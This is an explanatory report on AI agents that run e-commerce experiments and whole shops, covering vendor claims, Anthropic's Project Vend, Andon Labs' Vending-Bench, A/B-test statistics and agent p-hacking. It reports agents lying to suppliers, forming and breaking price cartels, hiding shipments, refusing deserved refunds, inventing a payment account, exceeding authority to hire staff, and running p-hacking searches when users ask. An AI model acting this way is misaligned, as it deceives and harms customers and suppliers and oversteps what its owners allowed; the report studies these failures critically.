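Runner AI (2026), a company that sells online-shop software, advertises that its product improves conversion rates "without human intervention". The software builds the shop, looks for places where visitors give up, and tests new layouts, wording and checkout flows around the clock. Runner AI staff have said the choice of what to test is "100% AI-driven".

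In *Runner AI*, a launch post on the website Product Hunt, founder Weizhi Li adds that merchants can see every experiment and set boundaries. An owner who does both has policy-level oversight, but the deployment is unmonitored if the owner does neither. The boundaries matter because the software also tests prices, which the owner's policy in the example shop forbids.

A visitor to the launch page asked how the product works for shops with too little traffic for a test. Li replied that its tools for producing marketing material and running advertisements help it gather significant results faster. Paid advertisements could bring in more visitors, but testing more material would require more traffic.

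Robynn AI (2026), by contrast, promises that its website product will publish nothing to the live site until a person approves it. The product's agents inspect each page, suggest improvements and prepare them for review. After publication, the product compares the site's analytics with the goals for the page and automatically reverses changes that do badly.

Robynn AI doesn't mention a control group. Without one, a holiday rush could make a bad page look good. The company's evidence consists of customer testimonials. One customer praises the product for continually improving the site "on its own", which seems to conflict with the promise of approval.

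Airship (2025), which sells tools for managing apps, websites and customer messages, also promises that a person approves everything before it goes live, and says brands can adjust the level of autonomy as the agents learn. In April 2026, Airship (2026) still described every AI-generated campaign as a draft that needs final approval. It also advertises that staff can apply its agents' recommendations "in just a few clicks", which saves time but makes it easy to approve changes without much thought.

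All of these are the companies' own statements, and no one appears to have tested them in an independent trial. The chief executive of a testing company has credited one shop's agent system with seven wins in seven tests, but that is also a vendor's account.

Shopify, whose software runs a great many online shops, is more cautious. Its assistant Sidekick can suggest actions, write code and change a shop directly, "all with your oversight", according to Shopify. A separate feature, Rollouts, offers A/B tests and staged releases. Retail Times describes it as a tool merchants use to schedule changes and run experiments themselves.

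Outside assessments of Rollouts are starting to appear. In *Shopify Rollouts*, Gjoni, who writes for an agency that runs tests for Shopify merchants, judges that the feature covers "less than the announcement suggests". The agency has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the assessment is of the testing tool, not of whether an agent can use it well.

### Who decides at each step

The table compares the systems on the five steps from data to live change. For the commercial products, it shows what the companies advertise.

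| System | Read the data | Propose | Build | Test on real visitors | Ship or drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Wang and colleagues | Agent | Person gives the first idea, agent the rest | Agent | Agent | Person reviews the metrics |
| Google Discover, Wu and colleagues | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person reviews before the start | Not stated |
| Meta ads, Gao and colleagues | Agent | Person approves | Agent, after a person confirms the plan | None reported | Person |
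| Meta's experiment assistant, Daley and colleagues | Agent | Person | Person | Person, with help from the agent | Person |
| AgentX at Kuaishou | Agent | Person approves | Agent | Person sets up the test | Person authorises the rollout |
| Model research at Kuaishou, Yang and colleagues | Agent | Agent, within set goals | Agent | Not stated | Person |
| A/B Agent at Kuaishou, Jiang and colleagues | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, but a person can stop it | Agent chose the final strategy in the trial |
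| *AutoLR* | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person chooses | Person |
| AWS design | Agent | Agent, after a person confirms the goal | Agent | Agent, with simulated visitors only | Software |
| Runner AI | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, within any boundaries the owner sets |
| Robynn AI | Agent | Agent or person | Agent | None mentioned | Person approves, software can reverse |
| Airship | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, after approval | Person |
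| Shopify | Agent | Agent or person | Agent | Person | Person |

None of these systems has published results from real visitors and also runs without any human decisions. A/B Agent comes closest, because people in its eight-day trial could only stop a dangerous strategy, but they had chosen the metrics and their weights. The AWS demonstration had no real visitors, and Runner AI, which advertises the most autonomy, gives no results in its announcements.

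Some shops may already run without any oversight, but their owners have little reason to publish what happens. The available evidence suggests that agents can do most of the work up to a launch, but there is almost none about what happens when no person decides whether to launch.

### From YouTube to a small shop

Some of the engineering lessons should apply to a shop of any size. For example, YouTube's agents made fewer mistakes when they wrote only the change to a file instead of the whole file. But a shop needs heavy traffic to measure small gains. The example shop would need about two billion visitors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05% improvement in its conversion rate. At 20,000 visitors a day, the test would take about 550 years. Even a 1.10% gain, the largest in YouTube's results, would take about 14 months to detect.

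The shop couldn't run tests as quickly as YouTube either. If it ran 100 tests a week and gave each one its own visitors, each version would get 700 visitors and about 21 orders. A 0.05% improvement would be worth only $18 a day in sales, so a language-model bill that is trivial for YouTube could exceed what the shop gained.

The fast loop helps YouTube use less live traffic for testing, but it relies on stored data that a shop lacks. YouTube can score a new ranking model using logs of what people watched, whereas a shop's logs contain no reactions to a page nobody has seen. Wang and colleagues also found that their agent tended to propose generic textbook improvements when it had no record of past trials, and a new shop would start without one.

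Shopify's researchers have built a tool that tests changes to a shop on simulated customers. Their paper, *SimGym*, says live A/B tests are "expensive or infeasible for many merchants". The tool uses a shop's visitor logs to create AI shoppers, which then browse the old and new versions of the site. The researchers report that it correctly predicted the direction and relative size of past changes' effects on how often real shoppers added products to their carts.

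This doesn't establish that the tool can judge a new kind of change. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, the conditions that make simulated tests valid can't be verified for new changes, and they become less plausible the more a change differs from past experiments. Those are the changes a shop would most want to simulate. The tool is still a research preview, and merchants have given it an average of 2.8 out of 5 in 43 reviews on Shopify's app store. The reviews measure satisfaction, not accuracy, but they don't suggest that the tool can judge new kinds of changes.

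A small shop has one advantage in that nobody has spent years tuning its site. At Meta, Gao and colleagues saw the largest gains on models that senior engineers had worked on least. A neglected shop may likewise have a few improvements available that are as large as the shorter form's, and so large enough to measure in two weeks. After those, most of the agent's changes would probably be too small to measure, even if it kept proposing them at the same rate.

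## What happened when AI agents ran whole shops?

A shop that sells its goods for less than it paid for them loses money, even with a better checkout form. Besides improving the website, someone has to choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers who want discounts or refunds. Since 2025, a few trials have given these jobs to AI agents, first in a simulated vending business, then in a real one in an office, and in 2026 in a shop and a café open to the public.

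### A month in charge of an office fridge

In early 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

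The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The staff also came in to restock the fridge.

Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When employees began ordering cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it quoted prices without checking the cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell at a loss. For a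 time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Customers also talked the agent into discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

An agent that judges itself by sales could easily mistake such generosity for success. Suppose the goods in the example shop's average $60 order cost $40 (an invented figure), so that 600 orders bring in $12,000 a day before other costs. The agent offers everyone 25% off, and the conversion rate rises from 3% to 4%. The shop now takes 800 orders at $45 each, so its revenue is still $36,000, but it earns only $5 on each order, or $4,000 a day. The discount would still clearly win an A/B test with conversion rate as the primary metric.

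Claudius's customers were unusual because they worked for the company that built the model and tried to make it misbehave from the start. Ordinary office workers might have cost the shop less money. However, Claudius ignored the $100 offer and overpriced the cola without being tricked.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, although its email tool couldn't send real messages. It later returned to normal, and Anthropic doesn't know exactly what caused the episode.

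### Newer models, new tools and an AI manager

The business did much better in the second phase. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), states that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end. The shop had also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The developers also gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could now send payment links to collect money before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its promised waits longer, but both were more realistic.

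The developers introduced these changes at overlapping times, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools and procedures. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes and says the research tools helped a lot. This is plausible because an agent that can see what a cube cost is less likely to sell it for less. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have helped the shop even with the old model and tools.

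Anthropic reports no comparison that would separate the causes, such as running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools in similar offices over the same weeks.

The developers put a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop could still lose the money it saved on discounts. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. This approval rate of nearly 90% is close to the rubber stamping that Feng and colleagues warn about in human reviewers.

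Anthropic suggests that the manager shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

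People still had to step in. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. After an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a colleague as chief executive, Claudius announced that he had been elected, and the project's overseers had to reverse the decision.

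Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The better results in Anthropic's own offices evidently depended in part on how hard customers tried to exploit the agent.

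The second phase also kept some per-decision review. The agent couldn't pay suppliers, so a person checked each purchase, but the agent could set prices and answer customers without asking. The improved margins therefore don't show how it would have done if it could make purchases on its own.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation that is better than the office shop for comparing models because every model faces the same task. In the current version, a model starts with $500 and one vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for products, negotiates with suppliers by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model also pays a $2 daily fee and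 goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments.

After its experience with real machines, Andon Labs added complications such as dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports the latest results, which cover Anthropic's Claude Opus models, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok. Three of the models also competed against one another in four games, with their vending machines at the same location.

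| Model | Balance alone | Balance in competition | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not in these games | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not in these games | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its earlier games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
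| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

An earlier Grok model, 4.3, finished with $35. Since the task stayed the same, the rise to $10,537 suggests that a better model can make a large difference without new tools or procedures. Newer models probably helped Project Vend too, but this comparison doesn't measure how much.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Opus 5.5 finished almost $2,000 behind the older Opus 5, but this could be luck, because the leaderboard lists a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5's average. Even GPT-6 Astra's score is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn. A simulated year cost $810 in fees for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which earned nearly as much.

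### Fixing prices and breaking the agreement

In the competitive version, called Vending-Bench Arena, the agents can email each other, and they have often done so to agree on prices. Suppose two neighbouring machines sell water that costs them $1 a bottle, and 100 people a day buy from whichever is cheaper (again, the numbers are invented). If both charge $1.50, each sells 50 bottles and makes $25. If they agree to charge $3, each makes $100. But if one then cuts its price to $2.80, it sells all 100 bottles and makes $180, while the other makes nothing. Each agent therefore has a reason to agree on a high price and then undercut the other.

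Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer 2026 game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

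Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to figures relayed by TechFeed. It dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 but didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both rivals undercut its prices. Without being told to, Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Collusion varies widely between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and scored lower. But the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. A business that changes its agent's model may get different conduct under the same instructions.

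### Lying to suppliers and refusing refunds

Opus 5.5 still deceived suppliers. In one run, it reduced the prices it had been paying by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those lower prices. In another, it claimed to be already paying a discounted price that its supplier had refused, and a competing supplier matched that price. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

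Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. The cases Andon Labs reports are therefore unlikely to be honest mistakes.

TechFeed reports that Opus 5 ignored customer complaints that deserved a refund, though it didn't make the false refund promises that Andon Labs had seen from Opus 4.6. The score is a bank balance, with no guardrail metric for whether the agent treated anyone fairly. Still, the highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so a high score doesn't require deception.

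Like AWS's visitors, these customers and suppliers were simulated, so the results can't show how real people would react or how many customers a shop would lose by refusing refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business.

In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 had shown the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. That result and the simulation's could both be correct, because a model may behave well in a standard audit and badly in a long contest for money. TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is not reassured by the possibility that the model knew it was in a simulation. He argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can do so reliably.

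In the office, the agent's main fault was giving too much away, while in the simulations newer models cheated suppliers and refused refunds. The models, instructions and customers all differed, so it isn't clear which of these tendencies to expect in a real shop.

### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines by August 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes AI agents that decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The company's staff may help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

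In 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, called Andon Market. According to Blooloop, it gave an agent named Luna a corporate credit card, a phone number, an email address, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, whose formal employer is Andon Labs.

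The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with no sign outside, no price tags and far too many candles. Its stock included four copies of a book about mushrooms. Odd stock can still sell, and a reliable figure for the shop's profit is hard to find.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In its first week of buying stock, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

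Distill Intelligence, a site that collects news about companies, reports café sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor. It is hard to judge from that figure how well the agent runs the business without knowing the period it covers or the café's costs. Mona also accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity, and it is unclear whether that was a good decision.

Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). That is true of most daily decisions, but Andon Labs chose the kind of business, took on the lease, employs the workers and has built in protections for them. The people in the shop and the café do the physical work, and the baristas also correct the agent when an order makes no sense. An agent running an online shop may have nobody to catch such mistakes.

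Even Andon Market's full financial accounts wouldn't show whether Luna is a good manager, because nobody knows what a person would have earned in the same premises, and some customers may come mainly to see a shop run by AI. An A/B test within the shop wouldn't answer the question either, because all its customers see the same shelves. A fair trial would need many similar shops, with an agent running a randomly chosen half and people running the rest.

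## Can the system tell whether a change worked?

A single change to a web page is much easier to judge than a shop manager's performance, because a site agent can randomly assign visitors to the old page or the new one. Each test has only a small risk of giving the wrong answer, but an agent that runs hundreds of tests and ships every change that appears to win will also ship some that had no effect.

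### How many declared wins are false

Suppose the agent tests 1,000 ideas. Of these, 100 truly raise the conversion rate and 900 do nothing. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the 100 good ideas. The usual threshold also lets 5% of useless changes look significant, half of them as gains and half as losses. So 2.5% of the 900, or about 22, pass as wins. As a share of all declared wins, the false wins make up

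0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.08) = 22%

A p-value below 0.05 doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the change works. That chance also depends on what share of the tested changes truly help. If a third of them do, only 6% of declared wins are false, but if 2% do, 60% are false.

Running more tests raises the share of wins that are false only if the added ideas are weaker, which they probably will be. For example, the shop's staff might test their 20 best ideas in a year, of which four truly help. They can expect 3.2 real wins and 0.4 false ones. If an agent then tests 80 weaker ideas, of which another four help, it can expect to add 3.2 real wins and 1.9 false ones. The shop gets twice as many real improvements, but the share of wins that are false rises from 11% to 26%.

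Shipping a useless change doesn't reduce sales, but someone has to maintain the extra code, and the agent may record a false lesson and propose more changes like it. The shop can remove most false wins by testing each winner a second time. Of the original 1,000 ideas, about 64 good ones and fewer than one useless one would pass both tests. The second test would also reject about 16 real improvements, and the shop would have to wait for each result.

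Real improvements also tend to look bigger than they are when they win a test. In the shop's two-week test, a variant has to finish about 4.2% ahead to count as significant. A change that truly raises the conversion rate by 2% will reach that threshold only about 15% of the time, by luck, and its measured gain in those tests will average 5.3%. After ten such wins, an owner who trusted the measurements would expect sales to be up by about two thirds, when the true increase would be 22%. The shorter checkout form's measured gain of nearly 7% is probably somewhat too high as well.

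### The limit set by traffic

Experimenters often use a simple approximation to work out how many visitors each version needs:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the current conversion rate and δ is the smallest rise the test should detect. The number 16 gives 80% power at the 5% threshold. To detect a rise from 3% to 3.15%, each version needs 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.0015², or about 207,000 visitors. For an 8% relative rise, from 5% to 5.4%, Shopify's guide to A/B testing gives 47,127 visitors per version, close to the formula's 47,500.

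| Rise to detect | Visitors per version | Example shop, 20,000 visitors a day | Small shop, 2,000 visitors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 3.30% | 52,000 | 5 days | 52 days |
| 3% to 3.15% | 207,000 | 21 days | 207 days |
| 3% to 3.06% | 1.3 million | 129 days | 3.5 years |
| 3% to 3.03% | 5.2 million | 1.4 years | 14 years |

Because the formula squares δ, detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many visitors. A small shop can't solve this just by running the test longer. Shopify recommends two to four weeks for a test and warns that longer ones are more exposed to outside influences. Over 207 days, the seasons change, competitors adjust their prices, and some visitors clear their cookies and are assigned to the other group when they return.

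An agent can write a new idea every minute, but the example shop has enough traffic for only about 17 tests a year that can detect a 5% rise, if it runs them one after another. It can run more by putting the same visitors in several tests at once, provided the changes don't affect one another. The small shop has enough traffic for fewer than two a year, so it would do better to save its tests for bold changes and fix obviously broken things, such as a payment button that doesn't work, without testing them.

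### Stopping at the first good result

The 5% error rate assumes that the agent looks at the result once, at a time chosen in advance. If it instead checks every day for two weeks and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, a useless change has about a 22% chance of looking significant, because each check adds another opportunity for a false positive. In simulations for *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying misleading analyses, this kind of stopping produced an error rate of 19.4%. With enough checks, a useless change is certain to look significant eventually.

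*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Koomen, Pekelis and Walsh, 2022) describes a test that lets the agent check results as often as it likes. The test works like a bet against the claim that the change does nothing. The agent starts with $1 and bets at fair odds as results come in. If the change does nothing, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The agent can therefore stop at $20 and conclude that the change had an effect, with a false positive rate of at most 5% however often it checks.

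The money in this bet corresponds to a ratio, Λ. Its numerator is the probability of the data if the change has some effect, averaged over a range of plausible effects, and its denominator is the probability of the data if the change has no effect. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the largest Λ so far.

A test that allows early stopping needs stronger evidence to reach the same p-value. If true effects are typically about 0.15 percentage points in either direction, the shorter form's Λ after two weeks is about 20. Its always-valid p-value is then about 0.05, compared with an ordinary p-value of 0.002. The method also doesn't protect a shop that stops the test after a busy Saturday, without data on weekday customers.

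Amboras, which sells online-shop software, says in *Agentic A/B Testing* that its tests instead have no fixed sample size and stop "the moment the posterior crosses 95%". The posterior is the probability that the variant is better, given the data and the prior (what the system assumed about likely effects before the test).

The choice of prior strongly affects how many declared wins are false. A flat prior treats a 50% gain as just as likely as a 0.5% gain. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the variant is better passes 95% whenever the variant is more than 1.645 standard errors ahead. If the system checks daily for two weeks, a useless change has nearly a one-in-five chance of being declared a winner. If 10% of ideas help and all of those win, more than 60% of declared wins would still be false.

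Defenders of this approach argue that a posterior stays valid whenever the test stops, which is true if the prior matches reality. Suppose the shop's variant has 340 orders after one day and the control has 300, with 10,000 visitors each. With a flat prior, the variant has about a 95% chance of being better. But if most changes move the conversion rate by less than 2% in either direction, a prior that reflects this gives a chance of only about 65% and an expected gain of under 1%, even though the variant has 13% more orders.

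Amboras claims that 38% of its variants win, that the typical test takes 3.2 days and that its false-positive rate is below 5% across 4,200 shipped experiments. It doesn't explain how it measured that rate. Doing so would require A/A tests or repeats of old tests. Amboras also doesn't state its prior. If it used a flat prior and checked results daily over two weeks, a 38% win rate could mean that about a quarter of the ideas truly helped and well over a third of the wins were false.

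### An assistant that wants to please

A good stopping rule helps little if the agent then searches the finished data for a better answer. Meta's ABTest Agent, which Daley and colleagues built, has strong protections against wrong numbers but still had this problem.

The agent has 97 skills, sets of instructions for combining tools to do a job. Of these, 52 concern whether a result can be trusted, for example whether the platform assigned people to groups correctly. Only 12 are for fetching and analysing results, the most common request. Diagnostics and health checks make up 20% of requests, questions about what a metric means 15%, exporting data 8%, troubleshooting 7% and general concepts 5%.

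Besides leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code, the team restricted how the model gets its data. At first, the model wrote its own code to fetch data, which was slow and often failed. The team moved most of this work to tools that accept a fixed set of options and reject invalid requests. The team also limited the agent's reference material to documents that experts had checked, which improved its answers by removing contradictory information.

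Suppose a user asks for a report on an experiment every morning. The model first checks which days have complete data, and the tools reject any date outside the experiment. The model must also check the experiment's health whenever it requests results. The reporting tool won't issue a report if a section is missing or a table doesn't come from one of the analysis tools.

These checks work only where the agent has to use them. When the team let it answer questions on a forum, with no template to fill in and no results to cite, its accuracy fell. The agent can also fail to load the skill it needs, with nothing to alert the user. But it is good at tracking down faults. In one case, it found in ten minutes that a metric was counting some events twice, a problem that would otherwise have taken a day to solve.

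None of this stops the model from choosing a misleading comparison, for example by p-hacking, which means searching through analyses until one gives a significant result. In some sessions the agent suggested dropping unfavourable days, and in others users asked for this kind of help and got it. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In another prompt, the user named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to remove it.

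A four-week test contains 22 seven-day periods. Even if the agent looks at only four that don't overlap, a change with no effect has about a 19% chance of showing a significant result in at least one. A long search of this kind would once have taken an analyst hours, but the agent answers each request in seconds.

Meta now audits finished sessions for three practices: searching across metrics or time periods for a significant result, excluding data after seeing the results, and extending a test after seeing interim results. Users may explore freely when looking for a fault, but a decision to launch should rest on criteria fixed in advance. Daley and colleagues don't say how many sessions the audit has flagged or whether any bad launches resulted, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

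*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) studied the same behaviour in 640 sessions. The researchers gave two AI coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, the data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused a direct request for significant results and called it misconduct, but they complied when the researchers asked for an upper-bound estimate and told them to report the most significant result from several approaches. The agents wrote code that ran through combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance.

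The study covers only two models and four papers, and newer models may respond differently. Its agents were also under pressure from a user. A site agent may not need that pressure, because it already has instructions to raise the conversion rate and it judges its own changes.

### How far a search can go

*p-hacking-skills* shows how many significant results a search can find in a dataset built to have a true effect of exactly zero. The software ran 25,920 defensible analyses of the data in about 12 seconds, and 1,268 of them (4.9%) gave a significant result. That is about what chance alone would produce, but an agent that reported only the best one could make it look convincing.

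The package corrects for this by repeating the whole search on 200 other datasets that contain no effect. In one example, the best analysis had a p-value of 0.001, but 64% of the searches on data with no effect found a result at least as good. A shop could do the same by shuffling the labels for which version each visitor saw, then repeating the agent's search many times. This works only if the agent has kept a record of everything it tried.

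*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) combines such a record with a final check on data that the agents didn't use in their search. The shop could do something similar by letting its agent explore the data from an old test freely and then running a new test of whatever the agent finds.

### The same data, different answers

Even an agent with no interest in the result has to choose how to measure it, and that choice can change the finding. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 copies of the coding agent Claude Code the same ten years of stock-market data and the same six questions. One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. 90 agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by nearly 5% a year. For one kind of trading cost,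 the question defined the measure exactly, and all 150 agents found a fall, with similar estimates.

The example shop could have the same problem, because the 25% discount described earlier increased sales if the agent counts orders but not if it counts revenue. Someone therefore has to define the metric exactly before the test (whether it reflects customers' interests is a separate question).

Asking a second AI system to check the work may not help much. Gao and Xiao had other agents review each report, but the answers varied just as much after revision. When the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, their answers became more similar on several questions, though largely through copying, and more varied on two others. The answers also depended on the model. On the market efficiency question, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one type of measure, while all those on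 Claude Opus 4.6 chose another.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets, run by AI agents using four models. The agents reached conflicting conclusions even though the quantity they had to estimate was fixed. Their instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking, and the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two extremes.

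The gap was largest in the dataset most like an A/B test, which came from a randomised trial. Even with random assignment, an analyst has to decide how to handle unusual cases and which adjustments to make. An AI auditor rejected a third of all the analyses, including 57% of those from the agents encouraged to p-hack, but the instructions still affected the conclusions of the analyses that passed. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

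Better models may not solve the problem either. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models on simulated hospital merger data with a known right answer. The models that were most accurate with neutral instructions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when the instructions hinted at a desired result. A shop that chooses an agent for its score on ordinary ability tests could therefore end up with one that is more easily swayed.

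### Seven wins in seven tests

According to EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization*, Jones Road Beauty's agent system won all seven tests it ran. Cody Plofker, the company's former chief executive, built the system. The claim comes from Drew Marconi, chief executive of Intelligems, which sells testing software. EMARKETER puts the typical win rate at around 30%. At that rate, the chance of seven wins in a row is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%.

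The system may really have had better ideas than most. Plofker also knew the business well, and the site may have had several obvious faults to fix. In either case, the system's next seven tests could be much less successful.

The definition of a win may also have been loose. If a variant only had to be ahead when the test stopped, even useless changes would win half the time, and the chance of seven wins in a row would be 0.8%. That chance would be considerably higher if a few of the changes were good. The count may leave out tests with no clear result, or include several versions of one successful change.

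This shop may also have drawn attention because its record was unusually good. Marconi called Plofker "the all-time leader in win rate", so he was describing the best record he knew of. If 3,000 shops each ran seven tests with a 30% chance of winning each one, there would be about a 48% chance that at least one shop won all seven.

EMARKETER gives no sample sizes, thresholds or test lengths, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Even if all seven wins were independent and fairly counted, they would be compatible with any long-run win rate above about 59%. To support its conclusion that automated testing can outperform testing led by people, EMARKETER would need to compare the two on the same site. A new test of all seven changes together against the old site would at least show whether the gains were real.

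### Can simulated shoppers replace real ones?

If AI shoppers behaved like real customers, a shop of any size could test as many changes as it liked. *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 simulated shoppers with different ages, backgrounds and shopping goals to test a change to Amazon's website. Half saw the usual list of product filters and the other half a shorter one. A test of the same change on two million real customers ran in parallel.

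The simulated shoppers made 403 purchases with the full list and 414 with the shorter one. Lu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with a chi-squared value of 5.51. An ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives about 0.8, with a p-value of about 0.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper also reports that the real customers' results pointed in the same direction. This is weak evidence, because in a single test the directions would match by chance half the time. The paper's main comparison lists the real customers' behaviour only with the old design, so it doesn't show whether the size of the effect matched.

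| Average per session, old design | Real customers | Simulated shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 15.96 | 6.05 |
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 |
| Products viewed | 6.96 | 1.87 |
| Filters used | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The simulated shoppers browsed much less and bought more than real ones, so a change that helps people who like to look around could appear useless in the simulation. Adding more simulated shoppers would measure their behavior more precisely but wouldn't make it more realistic. Lu and colleagues recommend the method for trying out designs early, before a test on real people, and not as a replacement for one.

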